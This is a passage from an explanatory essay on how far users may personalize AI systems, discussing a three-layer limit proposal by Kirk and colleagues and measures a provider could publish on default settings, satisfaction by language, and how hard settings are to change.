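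Kirk and colleagues (2024) propose three layers of limits on personalization, in which no layer can permit what a higher one forbids. The law comes first and rules out things like child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Each company's policies come next and cover contentious matters, such as whether users can give a model far-left or far-right values. Everything else is up to the user, including reading level, style and what the system remembers.

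Two companies could reasonably draw the middle line in different places. Users can then move to a provider that suits them better, but someone with an unusual political outlook may have to compare several. The proposal settles what users may change, but not what the default should be. For example, users are clearly free to choose long or short answers, but deciding which should be the default is just as hard as before.

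### What a provider could publish

The most useful figure would be the satisfaction of users who have never changed a setting, broken down by language so that a good average can't hide a badly served group. It would need to include people who have stopped using the product, because the least satisfied are the most likely to leave. Ratings alone are not enough, since people sometimes rate flattering or one-sided answers highly. A provider could also show the same users a default answer and an alternative, without saying which was which, and publish how often they preferred the alternative.

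The provider could also measure how hard its settings are to change. It could ask speakers of each language to make the AI's answers shorter, then report how long they took and how many gave up. Someone who uses a screen reader might need ten minutes for a change that takes another person 20 seconds. The provider could then estimate the effort that was assumed for the hundred users.

Finally, a provider could give a small random sample of users a different default for a month and publish how many changed it back. With long answers as the default, the hundred users would all look content. If the provider tried short answers on them, 80 would switch back and 20 would not. Some of those 20 might not have found the menu, so the provider would have to ask them which length they preferred.
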